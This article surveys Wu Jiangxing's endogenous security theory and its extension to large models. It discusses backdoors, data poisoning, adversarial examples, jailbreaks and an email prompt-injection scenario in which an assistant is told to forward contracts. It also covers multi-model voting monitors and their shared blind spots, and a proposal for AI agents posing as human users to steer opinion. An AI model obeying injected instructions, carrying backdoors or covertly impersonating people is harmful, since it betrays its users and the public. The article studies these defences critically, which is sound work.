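# Wu Jiangxing on the security of large language models and generative AI

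## Wu Jiangxing's theory of endogenous security before ChatGPT

Wu Jiangxing (邬江兴) is a Chinese communications and computer engineer who developed a theory of cybersecurity called endogenous security. He holds that every digital system contains flaws and nobody will ever find them all, so protection has to come from how the system is built. He first developed the theory for ordinary servers, routers and control equipment, and since 2023 he has applied it to large models, the neural networks behind services such as ChatGPT. *Cyberspace Endogenous Safety and Security* (2022), one of the main statements of the theory, reached the journal *Engineering* in April 2020 and appeared online in August 2021.

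Zhang (2024) writes in *科技创新，弯道超车不如换道冲锋*, a newspaper profile, that Wu was born in 1953 to a military family, joined the army at sixteen and first worked with computers as a data-entry operator. He made his name with the HJD04, a large digital telephone exchange that his team finished in 1991, when foreign suppliers dominated the Chinese market. He adapted its design from a computer project that the state had cancelled. He later became a major general, joined the Chinese Academy of Engineering in 2003 and ran the PLA Information Engineering University until 2013. He directs the National Digital Switching System centre in Zhengzhou, and Greater Bay Area Science Forum's *Wu Jiangxing* (2023) also lists senior posts in the 863 programme, a state high-technology research scheme. His papers give Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing as a second affiliation. Zhao (2024) writes in *邬江兴与同学们谈增强创新自信的故事*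 that he set up a testbed there in 2017 where outside hackers are invited to attack products. He is also a professor of computer science at Fudan University in Shanghai and heads its big-data institute. He is a different person from Wu Hequan (邬贺铨), another academician who speaks at the same conferences.

### Why flaws are permanent

In *Cyberspace Endogenous Safety and Security*, Wu (2022) argues that an outside attack does damage only through something already inside the target. He calls this an endogenous security problem, a danger that comes from the system's own make-up. Any program or chip does things beyond what its designers intended, which Wu calls its "dark functions". In the narrow sense, these are side effects, vulnerabilities and natural failures, while the general sense also includes functions deliberately built in and hidden from the user, such as backdoors.

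One of his examples is the blockchain, a shared ledger that can be trusted as long as no one controls more than half of the machines that maintain it. But a single commercial product may run on more than half of those machines, and a flaw in that product could let an attacker control the majority.

Wu quotes Hegel on contradiction as the root of movement to give his theory a philosophical basis, but he relies mainly on practical arguments. The number of vulnerabilities grows with the amount of code, and engineers cannot check complex code completely. Products also come from long international supply chains, where someone could insert a backdoor at any link, and Wu thinks it almost impossible for one country to make everything itself. Defenders also cannot estimate the probability that a particular flaw will surface next or that a particular attacker will exploit it. Wu borrows the economist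 Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which has a known probability, and uncertainty, which does not, and treats endogenous security problems as uncertainty.

He concludes that nobody can eliminate such problems in theory or in engineering. His reasons do not fully support "in theory", because he observes that no adequate method exists for finding every flaw but does not prove that a program of a given size must contain one. Wu (2022), in *Problems and solutions regarding generalized functional safety in cyberspace*, more cautiously calls the complete scrutiny of complex systems an insurmountable challenge "at least for the foreseeable future". This version of the claim is a forecast about tools, and it is plausible for large systems assembled from other people's parts.

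If attacks work only through internal flaws, and those flaws will remain, the designer can only try to stop a flaw in one part from determining what the whole system does. In Wu's view, adding a scanner or a firewall does not solve the problem, because the added component has dark functions of its own. He draws instead on the vertebrate immune system, whose inborn defences clear most invading microbes without prior exposure to them. He uses the term "endogenous security" for this kind of protection, which comes from a system's structure rather than from added tools.

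### How dynamic heterogeneous redundancy works

Wu proposes a structure called dynamic heterogeneous redundancy (DHR), which earlier papers also call mimic defence. It is based on what he calls the relatively correct axiom, which is that everyone has shortcomings, but people who do the same task independently rarely all make the same mistake. Designers of flight controllers applied this idea in the 1970s by running dissimilar computers side by side and comparing their results.

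Take a website that runs on three web servers, one using Linux, one Windows and one FreeBSD, all holding the same pages. In Wu's vocabulary these are executors, differently built components that do the same job. Combining the workflow in Wu's functional-safety paper with the plainer description by Fu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *An Input-Aware Mimic Defense Theory and its Practice*, a request passes through the system like this:

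1. An input agent copies the request and sends it to all three servers, which process it separately.
2. An adjudicator compares the three replies. If enough of them match under the current rule, say two out of three, it releases the matching reply.
3. A reply that differs counts as a sign of trouble, whatever caused it. A controller cleans the server that produced it, or replaces that server with a differently built one from a pool of spares.
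4. If too few replies match, the system changes the rule or exchanges servers, and repeats the comparison until enough of them do.

The controller can also swap servers on an outside instruction, even when nothing looks wrong. This distinguishes DHR from the old flight computers. An attacker facing a fixed set of machines has time to probe, learn from each failure and reuse whatever worked, but changing the set makes that knowledge outdated. Parts of the scheme also have precedents in security. *N-Variant Systems*, an earlier American design, ran variants of a program in parallel and restarted them in a known clean state whenever their behaviour diverged.

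The loop works without a description of the attack. Unlike a virus scanner, which has to recognise something about the virus, the adjudicator only has to detect that one reply differs from the others. Suppose an intruder uses an unreported flaw in Linux to make the server running it return a file of passwords. The other two servers return an error page, so the system sends out the error page. For this reason, Wu calls attacks through unknown vulnerabilities, backdoors and Trojans "ineffective in principle" against such a system.

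The principle covers only attacks that change some replies but not others. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password gets the same correct page from all three servers, so the adjudicator finds no discrepancy. Wu acknowledges that DHR cannot guarantee protection against password cracking, certificate theft or serious flaws in the communication protocol, and that it still needs encryption and authentication.

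### When the executors fail together

The Linux break-in is a differential-mode failure, meaning the executors give different outputs, so comparison can reveal it. In a common-mode failure, enough executors give the same wrong output for it to pass adjudication. Suppose all three servers run the same shopping-cart program, and the program has a flaw that works on any operating system. One malicious request then gets the same stolen record from each server, and the adjudicator releases it without an alarm. Wu concedes that DHR in theory does not have the desired effect when a flaw is in shared application software and its effects stay there, and that engineers must find and block the flaw by other means.

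An attack also succeeds if two of the three servers return the same wrong reply. The adjudicator then releases the wrong page and, under a simple majority rule, marks the one healthy server as suspect. Wu answers that the disagreement still triggers an exchange of servers, so the attacker cannot keep control for long. But if the controller replaces only the server that disagreed, the two compromised servers stay in place.

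The protection therefore depends on how often executors fail together. If each of three servers fails on a given request with probability *p*, and the failures are independent, at least two fail with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. For *p* = 1/100, that is about 3 in 10,000, roughly one-thirtieth the failure rate of a single server. Fu and colleagues state the general rule that a system with 2*l* + 1 executors and majority voting fails when *l* + 1 of them fail at once. Wu attaches two conditions to his axiom, that each member usually gets the task right and that the members do not collude. The first matters because a majority does worse than a single server when *p* is above 1/2. But the thirtyfold reduction depends on failures being independent, which the absence of collusion does not guarantee.

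In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of an anti-missile program from one specification, under instructions not to discuss the work with each other. Six versions never failed in a million random tests, and the rest passed more than 99% of them. Yet two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two tests. Given the individual failure rates, only about 126 tests would have had shared failures if the failures were independent. Programmers had made the same mistakes without colluding. Four, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong results when the arithmetic has limited precision. Knight and Leveson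 concluded that parallel versions may be less reliable than the independence formula predicts, not that they are useless.

The evidence on operating systems is more encouraging. In *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2014) examined about 18 years of entries in the US national vulnerability database for 11 operating systems and found few shared vulnerabilities for several combinations. So the three-server website is a sensible design if its owner chooses the operating systems well and the software on top of them differs too.

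Wu says that sufficiently different executors would rule out common-mode failure altogether, but that they are very expensive to build and maintain. He says that constantly exchanging executors lets a designer get by with less difference between them. Fu and colleagues found a gap in this approach, because a scheduler can keep changing the set of executors while the same few shared vulnerabilities persist from one set to the next. They propose choosing replacements by comparing flaws over time as well as between the executors running at one moment.

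Fu and colleagues define the heterogeneity of two executors as one minus the probability that both fail on a random input. Calculating it exactly would require a complete list of the inputs on which each executor fails. Nobody has such a list, so they estimate heterogeneity from known inputs. DHR can react to an attack without prior knowledge, but measuring how safe it is requires some knowledge of how the executors' flaws overlap. Random inputs also understate the risk, because an attacker looks for inputs on which both executors fail.

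*Theoretical Foundations and Architectural Evolution of Cyberspace Endogenous Security* (2026), a sympathetic Chinese survey, lists the assumptions behind DHR. The adjudicator and scheduler must be trustworthy, either inside protected hardware or as formally verified modules, and executors must be free of targeted malicious code when they enter service. These assumptions are hard to reconcile with Wu's claim that components may contain any endogenous security problem. Wu asks whether every add-on defence is itself secure, and the same question applies to his adjudicator. His best reply is that a small comparison module is far easier to verify than a web server and its operating system.

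### Accidents and attacks as one problem

Flight computers came out of reliability engineering, which deals with worn parts and unintentional design errors. Wu's second major claim is that the same structure can handle accidents and attacks together. He calls the result "generalized functional safety."

Functional safety ordinarily means that a device responds correctly to its inputs even when something inside it breaks. Carmakers have had a standard for it, ISO 26262, since 2011. But a modern car also runs tens of millions of lines of code and connects to networks, so its brakes can fail because a component wore out or because someone interfered with the software. Engineers can assign a probability to a component wearing out but not to an attack, and Wu points out that a design's reliability rating, however high, holds only until an attack succeeds. He defines a system as having generalized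 functional safety if its structure keeps a function within a designed, measurable margin under random faults and also keeps it reliable against attacks on internal flaws.

DHR fits the definition because the adjudicator detects wrong outputs without identifying their cause. A failed memory chip and a break-in on the Linux server both appear as one reply that disagrees with two others, and both lead to the same repair. For differential-mode failures, this is useful because one mechanism replaces two that might interfere with each other.

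Wu also wants a calculable failure rate for attacks. He draws on Claude Shannon, who proved in the 1940s that a sender can get messages through a noisy channel with as few errors as desired if the messages carry suitable redundancy and the transmission rate stays below the channel's capacity. Wu treats an attack as another kind of noise and the parallel executors as the redundancy. In Shannon's model the noise is random and the channel has no memory, but an attacker chooses what to send and remembers what worked. Wu's "coding channel theory" therefore relies on DHR's cleaning and exchange to wipe out that memory and make the outcome of attacks random. According to its second existence theorem, enough parallel channels can make the probability of a wrong output as small as one likes.

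However, the theorem as Wu states it assumes that disturbances arrive randomly, and its guarantee requires many channels, while a practical system may have only three executors. The 2026 survey lists a strict upper bound against a strong adversary among the field's open problems and says that the support for DHR so far is mainly experimental and probabilistic.

Much of that support comes from attack trials. China Daily's *Chinese lab develops server resistant to cyber attacks* (2020) reported on a server that Wu's team had developed at Purple Mountain Laboratories, and said that no equipment of endogenous security design had been breached after more than 6 million attacks. *Theoretical Foundations and Architectural Evolution of Cyberspace Endogenous Security* describes a 2020 contest in which 40 teams launched over 950,000 attacks on industrial internet devices without interrupting service,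 and benchmark tests in which nearly all differential-mode disturbances were suppressed. These are respectable results for the failures DHR was designed to catch. The attack counts are much weaker evidence about common-mode failure, because even a million attacks on flaws in single executors don't test how the system would handle a well-aimed attack on a flaw they share.

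## What Wu said was wrong with large models after ChatGPT, 2023 to 2025

By the summer after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, researchers around Wu had extended endogenous security to AI. *On challenges of AI to cognitive security and safety*, by Huang, Zheng and Shang, uses Wu's vocabulary to classify the dangers of AI systems. The paper came from his centre in Zhengzhou and from Fudan University, and appeared in the journal *Security and Safety* on 30 June 2023. But it mentions Wu only in the third person, as the originator of mimic defence, and credits its theoretical framework to Xiangyang Xue. It is therefore evidence of how Wu's colleagues interpreted the theory. It is unconfirmed whether Wu used the same terms in his own talks between 2023 and 2025.

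It is easy to credit Wu Jiangxing with other people's remarks from these years. For example, it was another academician, Wu Hequan, who told the Internet Security Conference in August 2023 that traditional protection urgently needed upgrading (Ma, 2023, *第十一届互联网安全大会开幕，业内大咖谈AI时代“数字安全格局”*).

At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen that November, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, made a point much like Wu's. Liu and Li (2023), in *数据投喂泄露隐私，算法生成虚假信息，大模型时代怎么防范安全风险？*, quote him as saying that all software, including large models, has vulnerabilities that attackers will exploit. But Zhou thought attacks on software and training data were relatively easy to deal with. He worried more about what models write, because attackers can easily get around their built-in guardrails. He suggested having a small model screen each question before the large one answers it. Wu's argument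 against add-on defences would also apply to this proposal, since the small model would have flaws of its own.

### Flaws in the model and flaws beneath it

Huang and colleagues divide the endogenous security problems of AI into "common" and "individual" ones. An AI system shares the common problems with any other computer system, because it runs on ordinary software and chips. They cite a 2021 evaluation in which 360 found more than 150 vulnerabilities in seven machine-learning frameworks, the code libraries developers use to build most models, including TensorFlow and PyTorch. It found over 200 more in the outside components that such frameworks depend on. For hardware, they cite a 2022 disclosure by researchers at the University of California, Riverside, of flaws in Nvidia's graphics chips that put users' privacy at risk.

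Individual problems lie in the model itself, and Huang and colleagues give three examples:

- An adversarial example is an input with small, carefully chosen changes that make the model misjudge it.
- A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in the model and later activates under particular conditions.
- Data poisoning is tampering with the training data so that the model learns the wrong labels or performs badly.

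The division is useful because the two kinds of problem need different repairs. The maintainers of PyTorch can correct a faulty line of code and send out an update. A model's weakness to adversarial examples comes from what it learned in training, so there is no single line to correct, and the weakness would remain even if the framework were perfectly patched. The boundary is less clear for data, because a common problem can produce an individual one, as when an intruder uses an ordinary software flaw to break into a server and alter the training data.

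The paper also applies Wu's older idea of generalized functional safety, which concerns consequences rather than causes. Once AI controls machinery or helps treat patients, an attack on the model or the software it runs on can stop the equipment from working as intended.

These examples fit image classifiers better than chatbots. The journal lists the paper as received in April 2022. If that is correct, the passages on ChatGPT were added later. Those passages are mostly about what people might do with generative models, such as producing disinformation or phishing emails, or feeding a model false information so that it gives biased answers. The paper does not mention hallucinations or jailbreaks by name. The closest it comes to hallucination is a remark that the accuracy of automated posts and comments depends on the training text and its statistical distribution. Correcting the resulting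 biases would mean cleaning an enormous amount of text, which the paper calls "difficult to achieve in engineering."

### From network defence to public opinion

The paper's main subject is "cognitive security", the protection of what people believe. It sorts propositions into those a person believes, those they doubt and those unknown to them, and describes manipulation as moving a proposition from one group to another. Someone who has seen a red object believes it is red, but begins to doubt it on hearing that a red lamp may have been shining on it. An adversary who controls enough of what people read online can change political beliefs in the same way.

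As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose "mimicry intelligence", in which AI agents would write like human users, work in groups on social media, and answer false information with comments and debate. Some agents would lead a discussion, some would follow, and some would act as roadblocks. The agents would produce content "aligned with mainstream values" and could put topics on the public agenda.

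The proposal has little to do with the protection Wu designed for web servers. Mimic defence varies a system's internal structure so that an attacker cannot rely on one flaw, whereas these agents imitate people to influence others. The proposal would also add to a problem the paper describes, which is that readers can no longer tell machine-written text from human text. The paper reports no experiment, so it gives no evidence that such agents would leave the public better informed.

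### Do large models amplify the problem?

Huang and colleagues expect flaws in AI to compound existing security problems. A working group of the World Internet Conference, with members from companies including Alibaba, Huawei and IBM, made a similar claim at Wuzhen in November 2023. Its report, *发展负责任的生成式人工智能*, warns that generative AI amplifies technical security risks, according to Liu and Li. In the terms of Wu's theory, the argument runs as follows:

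1. AI systems run on software and chips whose flaws nobody can list completely.
2. A model adds flaws of its own, which come from its data and training.
3. Industry, transport, medicine and the media are building models into their work, so a wrong output reaches more people and machines.
4. Attackers can use the model's flaws and the underlying software's flaws together.
5. Therefore, large models amplify endogenous security problems.

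The first premise is true of any computer system, and the second shows only that models add to the total. The third supports amplification, but it applies equally to any widely used product, such as a popular web server. So only the fourth premise could show that large models amplify flaws in some special way.

That premise is reasonable when a model can act. Suppose an assistant can read its owner's email and send files. An attacker sends an email containing an instruction to forward the owner's contracts. An ordinary mail program would only display the instruction, but the assistant may obey it. Because the model has difficulty separating information from instructions, the attacker could then use everything else the assistant has access to. A chatbot without such access can still mislead its user, but it can't send the files.

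Neither the paper nor the Wuzhen report compares similar systems with and without a large model, so neither measures the size of the effect.

### Hallucinations and backdoors

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Shi Lin of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, explains the mechanism in Ma's *人工智能幻觉，怎么破？*, a report on an expert discussion. A model builds its answer by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, and it favours expressions that were frequent in its training data. If it chooses a wrong word, the words that follow build on the mistake. This can happen without anyone planting the error, whereas a software backdoor is code written and hidden by someone who knows which input activates it.

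Wu's pre-ChatGPT definitions are broad enough to cover both. A hallucination would count as one of his "dark functions" because it is a side effect of a system built to produce plausible text. A firewall around the model also does not stop either of them.

But hallucination does not fit well with Wu's view that nobody can assign a probability to endogenous security problems. In *警惕 AI“信口开河”*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues tested 37 Chinese and American models for two kinds of hallucination, contradicting known facts and departing from the material or context that the user supplied. Two versions of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, came first and second, and most models were worse at avoiding factual errors than at staying faithful to the context. So researchers can measure hallucination and developers can reduce it, although the rate depends on the questions. A backdoor does nothing until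 its trigger appears, so a tester could ask a million ordinary questions to measure how often a model hallucinates without learning anything about the backdoor.

Developers and users also have some control over hallucination and, unlike with a backdoor, may have reason to adjust it. Yu, Jin and Su (2026), in *大模型幻觉的表现特征、效应争议及潜在价值*, agree that technical means can hardly eliminate hallucination, but they think the acceptable rate depends on the use. They discuss "temperature", a setting that determines how readily a model picks less likely words. A novelist may accept more errors in exchange for more surprising ideas, while a doctor would not.

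A 2025 proof by Adam Kalai and three co-authors helps show how permanent the problem is. They proved that a model trained to reproduce the patterns in its data will make some false statements even if the data contain no errors. The clearest case is facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The proof applies to a model that answers, but a model can also learn to say that it does not know. Kalai and his co-authors said that the usual tests discourage this by giving no credit for admitting ignorance.

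Hallucination therefore resembles a worn component more than a backdoor. Both can still fall under Wu's generalized functional safety, and attackers sometimes exploit hallucinations. Coding models, for example, occasionally recommend software packages that do not exist. An attacker can register the invented name, publish malicious code under it and wait for a programmer to install it. But putting hallucinations and backdoors in the same category does not show that the same defence works against both. A defence that catches a backdoor in one model may do nothing about a falsehood that many models learned from the same web pages.

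### How opaque are the models?

Huang and colleagues link several attacks, including poisoning and model theft, to the "black-box characteristics" of AI. Engineers can read every number inside a neural network without knowing what it does. If they could fully follow the model's reasoning, they could in principle look for a backdoor directly instead of waiting for it to be triggered.

By 2025, large models were no longer completely black boxes. In March of that year, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced some of the internal steps of their model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas and then arrived at Austin. When they replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the representation helped cause the answer.

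The same team found a mechanism behind some hallucinations. The model had a default tendency to decline questions, which was suppressed when it recognised a familiar name. This could happen even when the model lacked the relevant facts, and it then made up an answer. But the method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even there it captured only part of the computation.

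Researchers can therefore sometimes explain how a large model reaches an answer, but in 2025 nobody could yet inspect a whole model and certify that it contained no harmful behaviour. A security argument like Wu's needs only this second point, not the stronger claim that nobody can explain a model's answers. Similarly, programmers can read the source code of ordinary software and still miss vulnerabilities for years. Huang and colleagues do not treat opacity as permanent either, since they call for research into more interpretable algorithms.

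### Other meanings of "endogenous security"

Others also use the term "endogenous security". Li (2025), in *Exploring Pathways for Cybersecurity Industry in AI Era*, reports that Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the security company Qi-Anxin, called on China's industry to "reshape endogenous security systems". China Daily (2025) reported in June that Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration of China, wanted a higher "endogenous security baseline" because many systems depend on open-source software. At Wuzhen later that year, 360 presented a white paper that used the term for the security of AI platforms, according to China Daily (2025). None of these uses implies Wu's architecture of parallel, differently built components.

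Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a more developed alternative in *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance*. The co-authors include Fang Binxing, another prominent Chinese security academician. The paper divides language-model risk into two dimensions. The first has the same Chinese name that Wu uses, 内生安全, translated in the paper as "internal safety", and covers harm that a model produces without malicious interference. The second, "application security", covers harm that an outsider deliberately triggers.

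The resulting classification is almost the reverse of the one from Wu's centre:

| Danger | Huang and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors and poisoned training data | Endogenous, individual | Application security |
| Adversarial examples | Endogenous, individual | Application security |
| Jailbreaks | Not named | Application security, as prompt manipulation |
| Hallucinations | Not named | Endogenous |

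The two groups differ because Wu's theory classifies risks by the flaw that makes an attack possible, while Jia and colleagues classify them by who sets the harm in motion. A jailbreak, for example, is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training was meant to prevent. Jia and colleagues count it as an application risk because an outsider has to write the prompt. But the prompt works only because of something in the model, so the jailbreak would be an endogenous problem by Wu's definition. Jia and colleagues partly concede this when they write that outsiders can use prompts to exploit a system's internal vulnerabilities.

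Jia and colleagues tested their scheme on 523 cases from 2021 to 2024, drawn from research papers, technical reports and incident databases. Six language models analysed each case, and human experts reviewed those on which the models disagreed. This produced 255 endogenous cases and 268 application cases. They describe endogenous risks as frequent but usually less harmful, and attacks as rare but more harmful. The case counts can't confirm this, because they reflect what researchers and journalists chose to record rather than how often each kind of failure happens.

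One of their own examples shows how serious a hallucination can be. Researchers had asked a search engine's chatbot ten questions about each of 50 common prescription drugs, and only 54% of the 500 answers agreed with the scientific consensus. Experts judged that 22% could lead to severe injury or death. Jia and colleagues score such a risk from 1 to 9 on five scales, and combine the scores as follows:

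- Impact = 0.6 × damage + 0.4 × affected users
- Likelihood = 0.4 × reproducibility + 0.4 × exploitability + 0.2 × discoverability

The chatbot scored 9 for impact and 7.2 for likelihood, which put it in the highest of their three risk classes, although no attacker was involved.

The two schools also recommend different defences. Jia and colleagues compare endogenous security to a model's constitution and application security to its immunity, whereas Wu had used the immune system to explain endogenous security. For hallucinations, they accept that some uncertainty will remain and recommend checking medical and legal answers against authoritative sources. For attacks, they rely more on barriers that stop known problems from recurring, such as filters for malicious prompts and checks on where models and data come from. Wu's main objection to conventional security applies to these barriers,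 because a filter built from known attacks may not recognise a new one.

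## Building protection from several different models, 2024 to 2025

Wu's alternative to such filters is to run several different models and compare their answers. He and 12 co-authors tried this on AI in *Harnessing dynamic heterogeneous redundancy to empower deep learning safety and security* (Zhang, Chen and Huang, 2024), published in the journal *Security and Safety* on 20 October 2024. They came from his centre in Zhengzhou, Purple Mountain Laboratories and four universities. The paper describes Wu's part as theoretical guidance and help with the manuscript.

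The team worked mostly with image classifiers and object detectors. The only language model was BERT, a 2018 Google model that the team used to sort text into categories. They did not test a chatbot or any other model that writes answers, and they leave open whether the method would work against jailbreaks.

### How the models differ

Three copies of one model would give little protection, because an input that fools one copy fools them all. Separately built models share this weakness to a lesser degree. Networks trained for the same task draw similar boundaries between categories, so an altered image that fools one often fools another. Zhang and colleagues accept this but argue that the models will usually make different mistakes. One may take an altered stop sign for a speed limit sign and another for a parking sign. Adjudication can then detect that something is wrong.

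A designer can encourage such differences by varying the training data, the network structure or the training method. The team combined the models' outputs by majority vote or by averaging, which can give different results. Suppose two uncompromised models each give "stop sign" a probability of 60% and "speed limit" 40%, while a model under attack gives them 10% and 90%. A majority vote picks "stop sign", but averaging wrongly picks "speed limit", whose average is (40 + 40 + 90) / 3, or about 57%. One very confident compromised model has then determined the result, which DHR is supposed to prevent.

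### What the 2024 experiments found

| Attack | Task and data | What the team varied | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images aimed at one model | About 10,000 ImageNet photographs in five classes | Image processing before training, such as edge detection | Accuracy of the target could fall below 1% while other models stayed above 90% |
| Altered images aimed at one of three models | ImageNet100, with 100 classes | Internal weights | Higher combined accuracy than two earlier methods |
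| Altered images aimed at all three models together | ImageNet100 | Training data | Accuracy fell, but the system beat two earlier methods against attacks that refine an image in steps |
| Backdoors in image models | CIFAR-10, small pictures in ten classes | Weights, through retraining | Attack success close to zero, with little loss of ordinary accuracy |
| Tampered links between academic papers | Cora and Citeseer citation networks | Two ways of cleaning the data | Smallest loss of accuracy among the methods compared |
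| Altered images aimed at one object detector | Several datasets, YOLOv3 detectors | Training method | Better detection than an ordinary group of models |

The edge-detection experiment gives the clearest support for Wu's idea, because the attack ruined one model and left others nearly intact. But the attacker targeted only one model. An attacker who knows about all three can look for an image that fools them all, and accuracy fell when the team allowed this.

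A test in the physical world also supports voting less than the team suggests. They made a pattern that hid the person holding it from one detector. A second detector also missed the person, and only the third detected them. Zhang and colleagues offer this as evidence that diversity works, but a two-out-of-three vote would have reported that nobody was there. A rule that accepts any single detection would have found the person, but it would also raise more false alarms.

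Both BERT experiments repaired a single model and used no voting. Such repair is useful, but it is not the protection that Wu describes. In the first experiment, the team retrained a model containing a backdoor on a little clean text, varied by swapping, adding and deleting words. Average attack success fell by only about 3%, while accuracy on clean text rose by about 20%. In the second, the team cleaned the model in three different ways and trained one new model to imitate the three results. They give an average of 24% for attack success and about 80% for accuracy, but label both figures as changes, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

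The team also entered its object detectors in the sixth "Qiangwang" mimic defence challenge, a public hacking contest that it organised. Contestants received one of the models and attacked the combined system. The team kept the other models secret, which made the system easier to defend. It says the system effectively resisted adversarial and backdoor attacks, but gives no count of attempts or breaches.

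All these experiments concern difference and redundancy. The team left the dynamic part of DHR, the replacement of suspect models, for later work. It also gave no figures for running costs.

### A later test on language models

Researchers outside Wu's school had also proposed comparing several chatbots. In *Jailbreaker in Jail*, Chen, Paliwal and Yan (2023) had already described a system that draws on answers from several language models and filters out unsafe or unhelpful answers.

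A group at Fudan, Wu's university, later tested a design inspired by DHR on current language models. Wu is not an author of the paper, *HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026). The design used one model to answer, rather than running several chatbots in parallel, and three small models from different families to check whether the answer was harmful. The system flagged the answer if at least two of the three classified it as harmful.

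They collected answers to 5,000 prompts from each of five models and tried all 20 possible committees of three judges from a pool of six. For comparison, they used three copies of one judge, Llama-3.1-8B. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the median for the mixed committees, then the result for the identical judges.

| Model that wrote the answers | Flagged answers that were harmful | Harmful answers caught | Safe answers flagged |
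|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 52.5% / 43.6% | 43.6% / 49.6% | 3.5% / 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 28.7% / 23.6% | 41.4% / 51.4% | 4.7% / 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 8.6% / 8.9% | 21.6% / 30.6% | 2.9% / 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23.1% / 32.8% | 49.5% / 37.9% | 10.8% / 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.0% / 34.0% | 68.2% / 36.6% | 12.9% / 4.8% |

The mixed committees caught less but raised fewer false alarms on the two GLM models, and caught more but raised more false alarms on the two Qwen models. Much of the difference therefore looks like a change in strictness. The mixed committees scored higher on F1, which combines the first two columns, for two of the five models, one of them by 0.2 points.

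Different judges sometimes corrected one another. In one case, all three copies of Llama passed a story about humiliating a boy, but two judges from other families flagged it. Answers with more votes against them were also more likely to be harmful. But for four of the five models, the typical mixed committee missed at least half of the harmful answers. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using a mixed committee to decide which answers need closer review, and they say that a fixed committee is not full DHR.

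A larger Qwen model supplied the labels treated as correct. Another leading model agreed with it on 99 of 100 sampled answers, but Qwen judged only nine of those harmful, so the check is weak evidence of how well Qwen recognises rarer kinds of harm.

### What a majority vote can gain

If three models are each wrong on 10% of inputs and their errors are independent, the chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1³ = 0.001. A majority is therefore wrong on 2.8% of inputs, compared with 10% for a single model.

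Now suppose that 5% of inputs fool all three models and the remaining errors are independent. Each model is still wrong on 10% overall, so it must be wrong on 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.26%, of the other inputs. On those, the chance that at least two models are wrong is

3 × 0.0526² × 0.9474 + 0.0526³ ≈ 0.0080.

These inputs make up 95% of the total, so they contribute 0.95 × 0.0080 ≈ 0.0076, or 0.76%. Adding the shared 5% gives about 5.8%. The individual models are no worse than before, but the vote fails about twice as often.

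Adding models helps much less when they share errors:

| Models voting | All errors independent | 5% of inputs fool every model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| Very many | Close to 0% | Close to 5% |

For groups of three or more, these figures are upper limits on how often a wrong answer gets through, because they include every case in which most models are wrong, even when their wrong answers differ. If one model labels a sign "speed limit", another labels it "parking" and the third correctly labels it "stop", no answer has a majority, and the system can raise an alarm or try again.

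### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies, which makes it harder for a designer to find executors that are both good and different.

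Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model in a group gets the same question wrong. He tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. Every model was wrong on 17 problems (5.2%), close to the shared 5% in the example above. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. On graduate-level science questions that asked for a written answer, the models all failed on the same 12.7% of questions. A system that chooses among the models' answers cannot get a question right when all of those answers are wrong.

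Josef Chen also showed that comparing models two at a time does not reveal this limit. If each pair among three models shares one error, all three may be wrong on the same question, and then no choice among their answers can help. Or each pair may be wrong on a different question, and then the third model is right. The correlations between pairs are the same in both cases. On the mathematics problems, an estimate based on such correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.1% of questions, less than half the observed rate.

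Correlation also reduces the benefit of each extra model. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the effective number of independent voters as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*γ*), where *n* is the number of models and *γ* is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand models are equivalent to about ten independent voters. Josef Chen found an average correlation of 0.46 among 15 models on a mixture of standard tests, and at that level three models are equivalent to about 1.6 independent voters.

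*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions about Colombian law, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so there was some disagreement on most of the questions the majority got wrong. A DHR system could treat that disagreement as a warning, but if it stopped whenever one of 15 models dissented, it would stop very often.

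Some evidence favours combining models. Josef Chen found that among groups of models of similar quality, those with less correlated errors perform better. *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026) describes a vote among three models that judge product searches. Two of them, with different architectures, disagreed on 14.2% of examples, so the vote could correct some individual errors. This was a narrow task with fixed labels, where voting should work best.

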